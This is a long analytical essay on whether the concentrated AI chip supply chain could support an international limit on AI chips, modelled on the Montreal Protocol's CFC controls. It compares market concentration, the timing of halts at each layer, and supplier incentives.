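The United States can require a licence for Korean memory on its own authority, but a treaty limit needs the agreement of whoever makes most of the product. In some chip layers, that is one company. ASML and TSMC each make more than two-thirds of the output in their layers, while five to eight companies together made that share of the world's CFCs. The gap is smaller for states, because two parties to the Montreal Protocol, the United States and the European Economic Community (EEC), together made 70 percent of the world's CFCs.

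### Why small numbers help

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups are better at securing things that benefit all their members. A member that leaves the work to others still shares the benefit, so each has a reason to hold back. One member will nevertheless pay the whole cost itself if

its share of the group's benefit > total cost ÷ total benefit

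Suppose protecting the ozone layer costs 20 and is worth 100 to a group of countries. A country that receives 30 percent of the benefit would gain 30 by paying 20, so it would act even if nobody helped. If a hundred countries each received 1 percent, none would act alone, because each would gain only 1. A small group is more likely to include a member whose share is large enough to act alone. Its members can also negotiate and notice cheating more easily.

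Olson's condition concerns shares of the benefit, which can differ greatly from shares of production. TSMC makes nearly all the world's AI processors, but it would receive only a tiny share of the benefit if limiting them made the world safer. Having a single producer simplifies the negotiation but doesn't give that producer a reason to want a limit.

In his 1973 article *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling examined choices in which each person does better by holding back, whatever the others do, although all would do better if everyone acted. He used the letter k for the size of the smallest group whose members gain by acting together even if everyone else holds back.

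In an example with ten producers, each one that cuts its output loses 3 and gives every producer, including itself, a benefit of 1. A producer that cuts alone ends up 2 worse off. Three that cut together break even, and four gain 1 each, so k is 4. The other six gain 4 each without cutting, so every member of the coalition is tempted to leave.

If producers outside the coalition expand enough to cancel half of every cut, each cut is worth only 0.5 and k rises to 7. If they cancel 70 percent, no coalition of fewer than ten gains anything. How large a coalition must be to gain depends on how much its members produce and how easily outsiders can replace what they cut.

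### CFCs on Akimitsu's scale

Akimitsu gives these values of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), using data as of July 2026:

- EUV lithography: 10,000
- Advanced packaging: 8,100
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM): 4,174
- Chip design software: 2,030
- Cloud computing: 1,410
- Use of leading AI models: about 1,150

Worldwide CFC production in 1986 had an estimated Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 790 to 1,330, equivalent to between 8 and 13 equal-sized firms. The equivalent is about nine firms for model use, seven for cloud computing, five for design software and 2.4 for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By this measure, the CFC industry was about as concentrated as today's cloud and model markets, and less concentrated than every chip layer on the list.

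These figures vary in reliability. Akimitsu labels each by its type of evidence, from official statistics down to proxies. The cloud index is a proxy because it substitutes companies' revenue for their computing power. The model index comes only from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, so it misses everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini directly. For packaging and HBM, Akimitsu relies on market trackers, whose estimates change from quarter to quarter. Counterpoint's shares for the second quarter of 2026 already give a figure of 3,910 for HBM. The EUV figure needs no market data because ASML is the only seller.

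Akimitsu's values are also lower bounds wherever a source groups small firms together. This hardly matters for packaging, where TSMC's 90 percent share contributes 8,100 and a single rival with the other 10 percent would add only 100. It matters more for design software, where Akimitsu reports that three firms have 74 percent. The only whole-number shares that add up to 74 and give an index of 2,030 are 31, 30 and 13 percent. None of the remaining firms can be larger than the third, so they could add at most about 340, raising the index to about 2,370.

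Akimitsu gives no index for foundries or accelerators, only the share of the leading country or firm. TSMC has at least 87 percent of leading-edge foundry revenue (for chips of the five-nanometre generation and newer) and Samsung has the rest, which gives an index of at least 7,700 for foundries. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power give an index of 4,280 for accelerators.

An index by firm can also be a poor guide to the number of governments involved. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample, and American ones released 68. The two states therefore accounted for almost 90 percent of the models, although the index by developer was only about 490. CFC production was also divided among many firms in a few states, but the pattern was weaker. Its index by state was about 2,780, counting the EEC as one state. The index by state of headquarters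 is about 7,100 for HBM and about 9,400 for accelerators.

### Counting the coalitions

The table gives the smallest number of firms or states that together make two-thirds, 90 percent and all of each layer's output, in that order. For CFCs, the EEC counts as one state, as it did under the Protocol.

| Layer | HHI | Firms | States by headquarters | States by plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1986 | 790–1,330 | 5–8 / 8–15 / about 25 | 2 / 4 / up to 16 | 2 / 4 / 18 |
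| EUV machines | 10,000 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Immersion DUV machines | 8,360 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 / 2 |
| Leading-edge foundry | 7,700 or more | 1 / 1–2 / 4 | 1 / 1–2 / 4 | 1 / 2 / 5 |
| CoWoS-type packaging | 8,100 | 1 / 1 / 4 or more | 1 / 1 / 2 or more | 1 / 1 / 2 or more |
| HBM | 3,910 | 2 / 3 / 3 | 1 / 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| Accelerator design | 4,280 | 2 / 3 / 7 or more | 1 / 1 / 2 | no plants |
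| Design software | 2,030 | 3 / 5 or more / unknown | 1 / 1–2 / unknown | no plants |

The counts of CFC firms are ranges because little was published about individual companies. If the companies in each country had equal shares of its output, the eight largest producers (DuPont, the Soviet Union, Atochem, Allied-Signal, Hoechst, Kali-Chemie, Montedison and ICI) made about 68 percent of the total, and about 15 producers made 90 percent. Under the assumptions that imply the most concentration, five producers made about 70 percent and eight made just over 90 percent.

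The counts of states are more certain. By plant location, the EEC had 41.4 percent and the United States 29.0 percent, for a total of 70.4 percent. Japan's 11.2 percent and the Soviet Union's 9.8 percent bring the total to 91.4 percent. If each EEC member counts separately, it takes five countries to reach two-thirds and nine or ten to reach 90 percent, and the full list has 24. Counting by headquarters removes Canada and Brazil, where the main producers belonged to American or German companies. UNEP's *Listing of Reporting Companies* (1982) names a DuPont company in both countries and an Allied subsidiary in Canada.

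The combined American and EEC share is higher in McDonald's figures, at 81 percent, but they leave out the Soviet Union and three of the five CFCs. A British industry estimate in Hansard covers four of the five CFCs and gives the EEC 440,000 tonnes, the United States 300,000 and the rest of the world 290,000. The combined share is then 72 percent, close to UNEP's figure. By any of these estimates, an agreement between the United States and the EEC alone would have covered more than two-thirds of production but less than 90 percent.

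**Lithography.** ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. For immersion DUV machines, Lin gives Nikon 9 percent of the market and ASML the rest, using data from about 2021. Nikon has 43 percent of the market for the older dry version of these machines, so even a limit covering two-thirds of that market would need both companies and the Dutch and Japanese governments to agree.

**Foundries and packaging.** TSMC's agreement alone would cover two-thirds of leading-edge foundry output, and probably 90 percent. The only other leading-edge foundries are Samsung, Intel and the Chinese company SMIC. Counted by plant location, 90 percent would require a second state besides Taiwan, because TSMC also makes these chips in Arizona and Samsung makes them in South Korea. TSMC expects Arizona to reach 30 percent of its newest capacity. If that happens, and TSMC then has 90 percent of the market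 and output in line with capacity, Taiwan would make 63 percent of these chips, and even two-thirds would require two states.

TSMC's 90 percent share of packaging is a rounded figure for 2025, so a small drop in that share would add another firm to the second count. The full count also includes ASE, Amkor and Intel, and there may be more firms, particularly in China.

**HBM.** In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent. It takes two companies to cover two-thirds of revenue and all three to cover 90 percent. SK hynix and Samsung are both based in South Korea and make their HBM there, so one government covers two-thirds whether companies are counted by headquarters or by plant location. Including Micron adds the United States by headquarters, or Taiwan and Japan by plant location. Bernstein estimates that Samsung has since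 overtaken SK hynix, but this would not change any of these counts.

**Accelerators and software.** The number of accelerator designers that would have to agree depends on how their shares are measured. Nvidia had 61 percent of computing power in the third quarter of 2025, Google 20 percent and Amazon 10 percent, so two designers cover two-thirds and three cover 90 percent. Nvidia alone accounts for more than two-thirds of spending. Covering 90 percent of chips takes four designers, including Huawei. American companies had 97 percent of the computing power, so the US government alone covers 90 percent.

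The three largest design software companies have 74 percent of the market. None of the others can have more than 13 percent, so an agreement covering 90 percent of the market would need at least five companies. Lin puts the American share at 96 percent, presumably counting Siemens EDA as American because it was the American company Mentor Graphics until Siemens bought it in 2017. If Siemens EDA counts as German, the United States has at most 87 percent, and an agreement covering 90 percent would need two states.

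### States that can stop a layer

Counting states by output share leaves out those that make little of the final product but control something its makers need. No German company makes EUV machines, but ASML cannot build one without mirrors from Zeiss, a German company. States can also be counted by whether they have an indispensable supplier. This gives the number of governments that could each interrupt production, rather than the number that would have to join an agreement.

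Three states would have to agree on EUV machines: the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. Japan would also have to agree on immersion machines because it produces them too, but Germany could still stop about nine-tenths of them, because the German firm Zeiss makes ASML's lenses.

A finished accelerator depends on at least six states:

- The Netherlands has ASML.
- Germany has Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML.
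- The United States has Cymer's light-source plant, and American companies sell most design software and, according to Lin, all the electrochemical coating tools that chipmakers use.
- Japan has 96 percent of the market for the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material.
- Taiwan has TSMC's main fabs and packaging plants.
- South Korea makes about four-fifths of the HBM.

The first four mostly supply equipment and software, so their refusal would affect new fabs and new designs before it affected fabs already running. Taiwan and South Korea supply parts of every new accelerator.

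The list could be longer. Lin finds that Austria's EV Group sells 83 percent of the tools for bonding and aligning wafers, Sweden's Mycronic 97 percent of one kind of laser lithography tool, and a supplier in Singapore 98 percent of certain assembly tools. But a large share of a small market does not prove that a supplier is indispensable. For example, Japan has 88 percent of the market for wafer handlers, but these are relatively simple machines that companies in five other countries also make.

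No supplier to CFC makers comparable to Zeiss appears in the published record. CFC makers started from carbon tetrachloride, which some developing countries also used as a solvent. A government that wanted to stop another country's CFC plants had no obvious component to withhold.

### Rivals and links in a chain

CFC makers sold nearly identical products, so any of them could serve another's customers. If the United States and the EEC, which made 70 percent of the world's CFCs, had halved their production and other countries had not changed theirs, world output would have fallen by 35 percent. If the other countries had instead doubled their production, world output would have fallen by only 5 percent.

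Olson argued that firms trying to raise prices by restricting supply need practically every firm to join, because a single firm that stays out can take most of the gain by selling more. Each firm can therefore hold out for better terms. The same reasoning explains why a CFC limit needed nearly all the large producers, even though two parties already accounted for two-thirds of production.

The layers of the chip industry supply one another, so each can restrict the rest. Take Nvidia's Blackwell package, which needs two processor dies and eight memory stacks:

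accelerators = the smallest of (dies ÷ 2, memory stacks ÷ 8, packaging slots)

A limit on one layer reduces accelerator output only if it is strict enough to make that layer the bottleneck. If there are enough dies for 100 accelerators, enough memory for 80 and enough packaging for 90, companies can finish 80. Halving the memory supply cuts that to 40, however many dies TSMC makes. Cutting the die supply from 100 accelerators' worth to 85 would not reduce output at first, because memory is already the tighter constraint.

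Akimitsu explains why losing an input can matter much more than paying extra for it. A rise in an input's price raises the cost of the final product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a part accounts for 1 percent of the cost and its price rises tenfold, the product costs only 9 percent more, but production stops if nobody can buy the part.

This gives TSMC and ASML a power that no CFC maker had, but some other large firms in the chain lack it because they have rivals in the same layer. If SK hynix stopped making HBM, Samsung and Micron could replace some of it by shifting wafers from ordinary memory. If Nvidia stopped ordering chips, TSMC could eventually give the capacity Nvidia had used to Google, Amazon and AMD. Nvidia has 61 percent of accelerator computing power, a far larger share than DuPont had of CFCs, but a limit on Nvidia alone would have the same weakness as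 a limit on DuPont alone.

Restricting AI chips therefore requires the agreement of only one firm at either the EUV or the foundry layer, and probably at packaging. At the HBM layer, it requires two companies or the South Korean government. Accelerator design is closest to the CFC case because a limit there has to include several competing companies, though the same government regulates nearly all of them.

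### How many for a limit that lasts?

A single holder can withhold supply but can't stop its customers from looking for a replacement. Buyers would also have to accept the limit, and states outside it would have to refrain from building their own supply. Each successful replacement cancels part of the cut and raises Schelling's k.

The number of firms or states that would have to agree can change quickly, even without a treaty. UNEP's *Background Factual Papers on Current Production Capacity, Use, Emissions, Trade* put the American share of CFC production at more than 70 percent in the early 1960s, so the United States alone would have met a two-thirds threshold. By 1984 its share was 34 percent, partly because of the American aerosol ban. In McDonald's figures, the combined American and EEC share of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell from 81 percent in 1986 to 77 percent a year later, because reported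 output elsewhere rose by 36 percent.

New producers were also ready to enter. Taiwan made no CFCs in the late 1980s, but Formosa Plastics planned to start in 1989. The Protocol's trade rules were meant to make staying outside unattractive. According to McDonald, members had to stop exporting CFCs to outsiders from 1993, on top of the earlier ban on imports. They were also to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and stop importing those from outsiders. They were to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing any, which could have included televisions and computers. The Protocol also discouraged members from giving outsiders loans or technology for CFC plants.

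The treaty also let developing countries that joined delay their cuts, and several expanded production in the meantime. UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on Information Provided by the Parties* (2001) shows that the seven developing countries with complete figures more than doubled their output between 1986 and 1999. By 1999, developing countries made 66 percent of the world's remaining CFCs, up from about 5 percent in 1986, and China and India alone made 46 percent. This growth did not defeat the treaty, because total production had fallen by 87 percent. But finishing the phase-out depended on countries that a coalition based on 1986 output could have left out.

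A high index can be a poor guide to how hard a supplier is to replace. Gallium, a metal that Akimitsu includes among the inputs to chips, is an example. China makes about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, so gallium's index is 9,804, almost the same as ASML's. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. Prices outside China rose sharply, and companies have since announced plans to recover gallium in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States.

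None of these projects needs a new mine, because gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western countries already refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing alumina and zinc production could yield five times as much gallium as the world now makes. EUV lithography has almost the same index as gallium, but a new EUV manufacturer would need far more than an extra stage in an existing factory.

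Restricting supply can encourage new producers to enter the market. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan gave up gallium production because Chinese gallium was cheaper. Akimitsu argues that private companies hesitate to build a rival plant when the dominant supplier can undercut them, and that they also need assured buyers. A supplier that stops selling no longer undercuts the new producer, and its customers turn to that producer instead.

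Because many inputs make up a small share of total cost, buyers can also afford an expensive substitute. ASML's EUV machine sales for all of 2025 were roughly a seventh of Nvidia's revenue in one recent quarter. A customer cut off from ASML could pay for a replacement much more easily than it could find the skills and years needed to develop one.

A lasting limit on new AI chips would thus need more states than the table suggests. The six states with indispensable suppliers are also the most capable of replacing what the others supply, and China has the strongest reason to replace all of it. Adding China makes seven parties, or six if the European Union acts as one, as the EEC did for CFCs. Counted the same way, four parties were enough to cover 90 percent of CFC production.

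Those six or seven would not all have to agree at the start. One government with an indispensable supplier could begin a limit alone, and the others' agreement would matter more as they came closer to replacing that supplier. Replacing gallium supplies could take a few years. ASML took about two decades to develop EUV machines, though a newcomer would at least know that the method works.

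## What would a halt at each layer do to the supply of AI chips, and how soon?

A government with an indispensable supplier could act alone to limit the supply of AI chips, but the supply might take anywhere from a few weeks to several years to fall. If the memory makers stopped shipping high-bandwidth memory (HBM), companies could finish new accelerators only until their HBM stocks ran out. If ASML stopped selling EUV machines, chipmakers would keep using the hundreds they already own. Neither halt would stop the chips already in data centres from running.

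### New supply and existing stock

The same sum applies to machines, memory and finished chips:

stock at the end of a year = stock at the start + new supply − stock used up or retired

A halt stops new supply but leaves the existing stock in place. Each HBM stack goes into only one accelerator, so inventories start to run down as soon as deliveries stop, which limits the total number of accelerators that can be built. An EUV machine can print wafers for about ten years, so halting sales of new machines limits how fast the industry can make chips. Reducing the computing power already in use would require someone to switch chips off or remove them.

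The times below are rough estimates based on how each layer works, since no government has ever halted one completely.

| What stops | Time until fewer new accelerators | Other products affected |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator sales | Immediate | Few |
| CoWoS-type packaging | Weeks | Few |
| HBM | Weeks to months | Few |
| Wafers of the five-nanometre generation and newer | Months | Phones, PCs, ordinary servers |
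| Servicing of EUV machines | Unknown, perhaps months to years | Phones, PCs, ordinary memory |
| Sales of EUV machines | Years | Phones, PCs, ordinary memory |
| Design software | Years, because finished designs stay usable | New chips of every kind |

A halt late in the chain can let parts from earlier stages accumulate. If only packaging stopped, TSMC could keep making processor dies and the memory makers could keep making memory stacks. Packaging plants could start turning that stockpile into accelerators as soon as the halt ended or a country left the agreement. A packaging halt meant to last would need a limit on dies and memory as well.

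### Five years without new EUV machines

Suppose ASML sells no EUV machines after the end of 2026. The example rests on these assumptions:

- Chipmakers have 365 machines at that point: about 300 sold from 2018 through 2025, all still running, and 65 sold in 2026.
- Without the halt, ASML would sell 85 machines in 2027, as it plans, and 110 in each later year, which is partly a guess.
- All machines print equally fast, fabs can use them as soon as ASML sells them, and chip output is proportional to the number of machines.
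- With servicing, no machine wears out.
- Without servicing, the fleet loses either 10 percent or half of its remaining capacity each year.

The two rates of decline are invented, because no chipmaker has published how long its EUV machines would run without ASML. They are far apart to show how much the chip supply depends on this, though a very slow decline seems unlikely because the machines need constant maintenance.

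The table gives the number of working machines, with the percentage of the no-halt number in brackets.

| Years after the halt | No halt | Halt, with servicing | No servicing, 10% lost a year | No servicing, half lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 365 (81%) | 329 (73%) | 183 (41%) |
| 3 | 670 | 365 (54%) | 266 (40%) | 46 (7%) |
| 5 | 890 | 365 (41%) | 216 (24%) | 11 (1%) |

If existing machines were still serviced, the halt would only reduce growth in chip supply. Chipmakers could make as many chips in 2031 as in 2026, and probably more, because servicing usually comes with upgrades. If upgrades raised each machine's output by 5 percent a year, the same 365 machines would print 28 percent more wafers after five years. Chipmakers can also run their machines for more hours. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* notes that fabs are already running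 older machines harder.

The effect in the first year would be smaller than the table suggests. Patel, a chip analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a fab takes two to three years to build, and that reassembling and testing an EUV machine at the customer's site takes many months. Machines that ASML would have sold in 2027 would therefore have made few chips that year. In later years the effect would be larger than the table suggests, because new machines print faster than old ones. Patel said their capabilities have more than doubled since the early models.

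Patel's figures also allow a rough estimate of how many AI chips a frozen fleet could make. He measured chips by the power of the data centres they fill. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 three-nanometre wafers, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million exposures, and the five-nanometre wafers and the memory bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year. So roughly 3.5 machines can print one gigawatt of chips in a year.

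At that rate, 365 machines could supply about 104 gigawatts a year if they printed only AI chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, and half the frozen fleet would be enough for that. Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is about a third of the speed ASML gives for its current standard model, so the fleet may be able to supply more.

Halting EUV sales alone would do little to reduce the supply of AI chips for several years, but also withdrawing service for EUV machines could reduce it much more.

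### When the memory runs out

There is no public figure for how many HBM stacks Nvidia, TSMC and others have in storage, so this example also has to assume one. Suppose they have enough for one month of production, the halt covers all three HBM makers, nobody else fills the gap, and accelerator production would otherwise have stayed at today's rate. Production of accelerators that use HBM would then stop after a month, and total output would be 8 percent of the no-halt total over one year, 3 percent over three years and 2 percent over five. With enough for three months, the figures would be 25, 8 and 5 percent.

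So the halt itself matters much more than the size of the stock, unless companies have time to build a very large one. They might, because negotiating a treaty could take years and buyers would see it coming. But the memory makers have no spare capacity, and Patel estimates that memory for one gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 170,000 DRAM wafers. Building a large stock would therefore mean fewer accelerators now or even less memory for everything else.

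Designers could try to work around the halt with chips that don't use HBM, but these would be poor substitutes when running large models, at least at first.

A stricter comparison would allow for growth. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing power doubles about every nine months. If that continued, it would be 2.5 times as large after one year and 16 times as large after three. A halt that kept it at today's level would therefore leave the world with 40 percent of what it would otherwise have had after one year, and 6 percent after three. That pace probably can't last for many years, because the fabs and machines behind it are growing more slowly. But an HBM halt would still have a large effect long before an EUV halt did.

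### Chips in data centres and CFCs in refrigerators

The Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem with existing stocks, because it limited the production of CFCs but let people keep the refrigerators and air conditioners they had. CFCs in a spray can reached the air within months, so ending production soon ended those emissions. A refrigerator held its CFCs for years, until it leaked or somebody scrapped it. Insulating foam released its CFCs even more slowly. Foam that lost 2 percent of its remaining CFCs a year would still contain two-thirds of the original amount after 20 years.

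These stocks, which ozone scientists call banks, kept leaking after industrialised countries stopped most production in 1996. The CFCs that had already escaped also persisted, because CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere for about 50 years on average and CFC-12 for about 100.

A limit on production would not cover existing accelerators, and this gap is more serious than the one old refrigerators left in limits on CFC production. The CFCs in old equipment can escape only once, so the stock shrinks as it does harm, whereas a chip can train one AI model after another until it breaks. On the figures in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the proposed treaty would allow for training a model. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do it in about three hours.

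Aging would not quickly remove the computing power already installed. Suppose every accelerator lasts exactly five years and total computing power doubled every nine months until the halt. Most of the computing power at the halt would then come from chips less than a year old, so the world would lose only about 2 percent of it in the first year, about 15 percent by the end of the third, and more than half in the fifth year alone. Owners who could not buy replacements would presumably try to keep their chips longer.

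Chips are easier to deal with than CFCs in one respect, because an operator can cut the power to a data centre in a moment, while nobody could switch off the foam in millions of walls. But that requires knowing where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It had identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total, although it was looking only for large sites.

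### Which layers are specific to AI?

Chips made with EUV machines are also in recent smartphones, game consoles and smart watches, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. Cars mostly use older kinds of chips made with DUV machines, so an EUV halt would affect them less than a DUV halt would. Limiting DUV machines, which can also make AI chips, would close an important gap, but it would also restrict the supply of chips for cars, factories and household appliances.

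HBM and CoWoS packaging are much more specific to AI. Most of both goes into AI accelerators, with smaller amounts going into scientific supercomputers and network equipment, and phones need neither. Accelerators are the most specific, although researchers also use them for work such as climate modelling.

An HBM halt could help buyers of other electronics. Memory makers could use the freed wafers to make memory for phones, PCs and servers, which is in short supply this year partly because of HBM. The memory makers would still lose a large business, and they and their customers would need time to adjust.

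A halt on EUV sales, by contrast, would leave chipmakers with a fixed amount of capacity to divide among their customers, and those who could pay least would lose out first. Patel put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data centre at about $50 billion and the cost of the EUV machines needed to make its chips at $1.2 billion. Buyers spending that much can outbid a phone company for wafers. If AI chips took a quarter of EUV capacity when the halt began, their production could still double, with other customers giving up a third of their capacity. Phones and PCs would become scarcer while production of AI chips, which the halt was meant to limit, kept growing.

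Patel thinks this kind of shift is mostly over. Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and SK hynix, and he said that no more capacity could be taken from phones and PCs. If he is right, an EUV halt would restrict AI chips sooner than the example suggests. But he also expected AI to take a growing share of chipmaking, and joked that consumers might be priced out. How far the shift goes would depend on what governments and the public tolerate. A treaty could reserve capacity for other uses, but it would then need to regulate what foundries make as well as what ASML sells.

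Foundries are a better place for such rules because they have the customer's design. TSMC knows which wafers carry accelerators and which carry phone processors, so a government could forbid the accelerators and still allow the phone processors. ASML cannot know what a machine will print over its lifetime. According to the notes to the proposed treaty, current AI chips are easy to recognise by their large amounts of HBM and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the basic calculation in AI. But designers could change those features to get around a ban, so the treaty bases its limits on clusters of chips on total computing power instead of drawing a sharp line between AI chips and others.

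### Where the proposed agreements would act

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published that draft treaty in November 2025. It would control existing chips and new ones separately. Article V gives members 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s and bring it into a declared, monitored site. Article VII requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify.

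Under Article VI, inspectors would track new chips from the fab until they are installed at a declared site. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The notes suggest starting with HBM, processor dies and the later production steps, and watching key inputs such as EUV machines. These are mostly the layers where a halt would reduce the chip supply quickly, so the same inspectors could enforce a halt.

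The draft avoids a general halt in production so that people can keep the benefits of existing AI. Its executive council, initially the United States and China, could cap yearly production at enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth. A ban on all new AI chips is an alternative in case tracking fails.

The draft's rules are stricter for machines than for chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling equipment for making AI chips would need the agreement of the whole council. The reason given in the notes is that chips usually last only a few years, while new manufacturing capacity can produce them for many. A country could join, build fabs and then leave. The EUV example supports this caution, since delivered machines would be the hardest part of the chain to take back.

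*How to Catch a GPU*, published in July 2026, compares the measures in eight proposals, including this one. Six would track chip production, but only two would cap it, and only those two would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Most of the proposals therefore use the industry's concentration to count chips rather than to reduce their number. The paper treats a halt as a last resort. It also points out that if inspectors track every new chip, they need to search only for hidden chips made before the agreement.

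In the April 2026 study of hardware-level governance, Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware. Export controls on chips and restrictions on chipmaking equipment are among the few enforcement measures governments can use now. But Ansari warns that export controls would become less effective if chipmaking spread, and that even if it didn't, training across scattered sites and better algorithms would weaken hardware controls.

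The study estimates that this opportunity will end around 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. These dates are rough because they rest on judgements about several trends. They matter most for EUV machines, because a halt there takes so long to have an effect. In the example with servicing, the number of machines takes about four years to fall below half of what it would have been, so a halt would have to begin by 2028 to have that effect by 2032. An HBM halt could begin as late as 2032 and still stop most new accelerators within months, provided the same three companies still made nearly all of the memory.

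## Would the firms and states that hold these layers agree to a limit?

Halting the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could stop most new accelerators within months, but a firm or government with the power to order a halt would have to want one. DuPont came to support limits on CFCs when they earned it little and it expected to earn more from replacements. The companies that supply AI chips are in almost the opposite position. Governments have restricted chipmaking exports together since 2019, but only to keep the technology from China, and mostly because the United States pressed the others to join.

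### How DuPont changed its position

When the ozone theory appeared in 1974, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile, it campaigned against regulation. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont and other chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into academic research and urged Congress to wait two or three years for the results.

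Consumers began turning away from CFC spray cans before Congress acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and other companies followed. That put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The lost sales left American producers with more plants than they needed, which kept prices flat after inflation for more than a decade.

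DuPont also spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner. Its scientists found several, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and customers would not pay more while CFCs were still for sale. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to regulate uses other than aerosols, and DuPont helped organise a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The pressure soon eased because the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules and scientists lowered their forecasts of ozone loss. DuPont then stopped funding the search for substitutes.

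British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began reviewing the evidence and found that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. EPA officials were then saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Steed and the Alliance's director believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September 1986, just after the Alliance changed its position, DuPont announced that it supported international limits.

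DuPont did not yet want a ban. It preferred to replace CFCs over 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted to do so in ten. DuPont supported the 50 percent cut in the 1987 treaty but still maintained that emissions at the then-current level posed no imminent danger.

That changed in March 1988, when a scientific group called the Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. It spent more than $30 million on research into substitutes that year and more than $45 million in 1989, which Falkner describes as the largest such effort of the time.

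### Science, profit or fear of regulation?

DuPont's executives credited the science for the company's 1988 decision, and one of them told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, also gives scientists the main role. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, he argues that an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries, persuaded the American government and DuPont, whose change of position altered the choices facing everyone else.

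Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. The two main CFCs earned little, and large customers received big discounts. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Making the substitutes required difficult chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in new plants, so few competitors could follow. Customers could afford the higher price because CFCs were a small part of a refrigerator's cost, but they would switch only if governments restricted CFCs.

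DuPont wanted a treaty partly because it feared stricter American rules. American producers had already lost sales to the aerosol ban while their European competitors kept selling. Further rules that applied only in the United States would have had the same effect, whereas a treaty would also bind European producers such as ICI and Atochem. DuPont's support depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give those producers a competitive advantage.

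Neither science nor profit alone explains DuPont's change of position. Substitutes were already likely to sell for higher prices when DuPont abandoned its research on them in the early 1980s, but by 1986 the science and the threat of regulation had changed. Yet Atochem had access to the same science and opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Unlike Atochem, DuPont faced an American regulator that wanted deep cuts. It also had years of research on substitutes to return to.

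The European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only one that left room for growth. They dropped their resistance after governments signed the treaty, and by 1988 an ICI executive was saying it had been clear for some time that CFCs would end.

DuPont did not get everything it hoped for. Electronics manufacturers stopped using CFC-113, the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business, and switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits from restricted CFCs. Congress also limited HCFCs, substitutes that damaged ozone less than CFCs did.

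### What the chip suppliers would lose

CFCs were a mature product with thin profits, while the main products in the AI chip supply chain are highly profitable. ASML made a net profit of €5 billion on sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*), a margin of 43 percent. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia's B200 chip imply a margin of 83 percent before design, software and other overheads. TSMC's operating cash flow is well over half of its revenue, though it spends much of that cash on new plants.

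Of these companies, Nvidia depends on AI most, because accelerators and the networking equipment that connects them bring in most of its revenue. TSMC depends on it less, because its most advanced chips also go into phones and PCs. EUV machines made up about 35 percent of ASML's sales in 2025, and chipmakers would still want some of them if nobody made another accelerator.

The memory makers come closest to DuPont's position. On Bernstein's estimates, HBM brought in only about a tenth of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and at today's prices a company that stopped making it could probably use the same wafers at least as profitably for ordinary memory. But AI is the main reason those prices are high. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a forecast that data centres will account for 70 percent of memory demand this year. A limit on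 accelerators would probably reduce orders for ordinary server memory just as the makers had more of it to sell.

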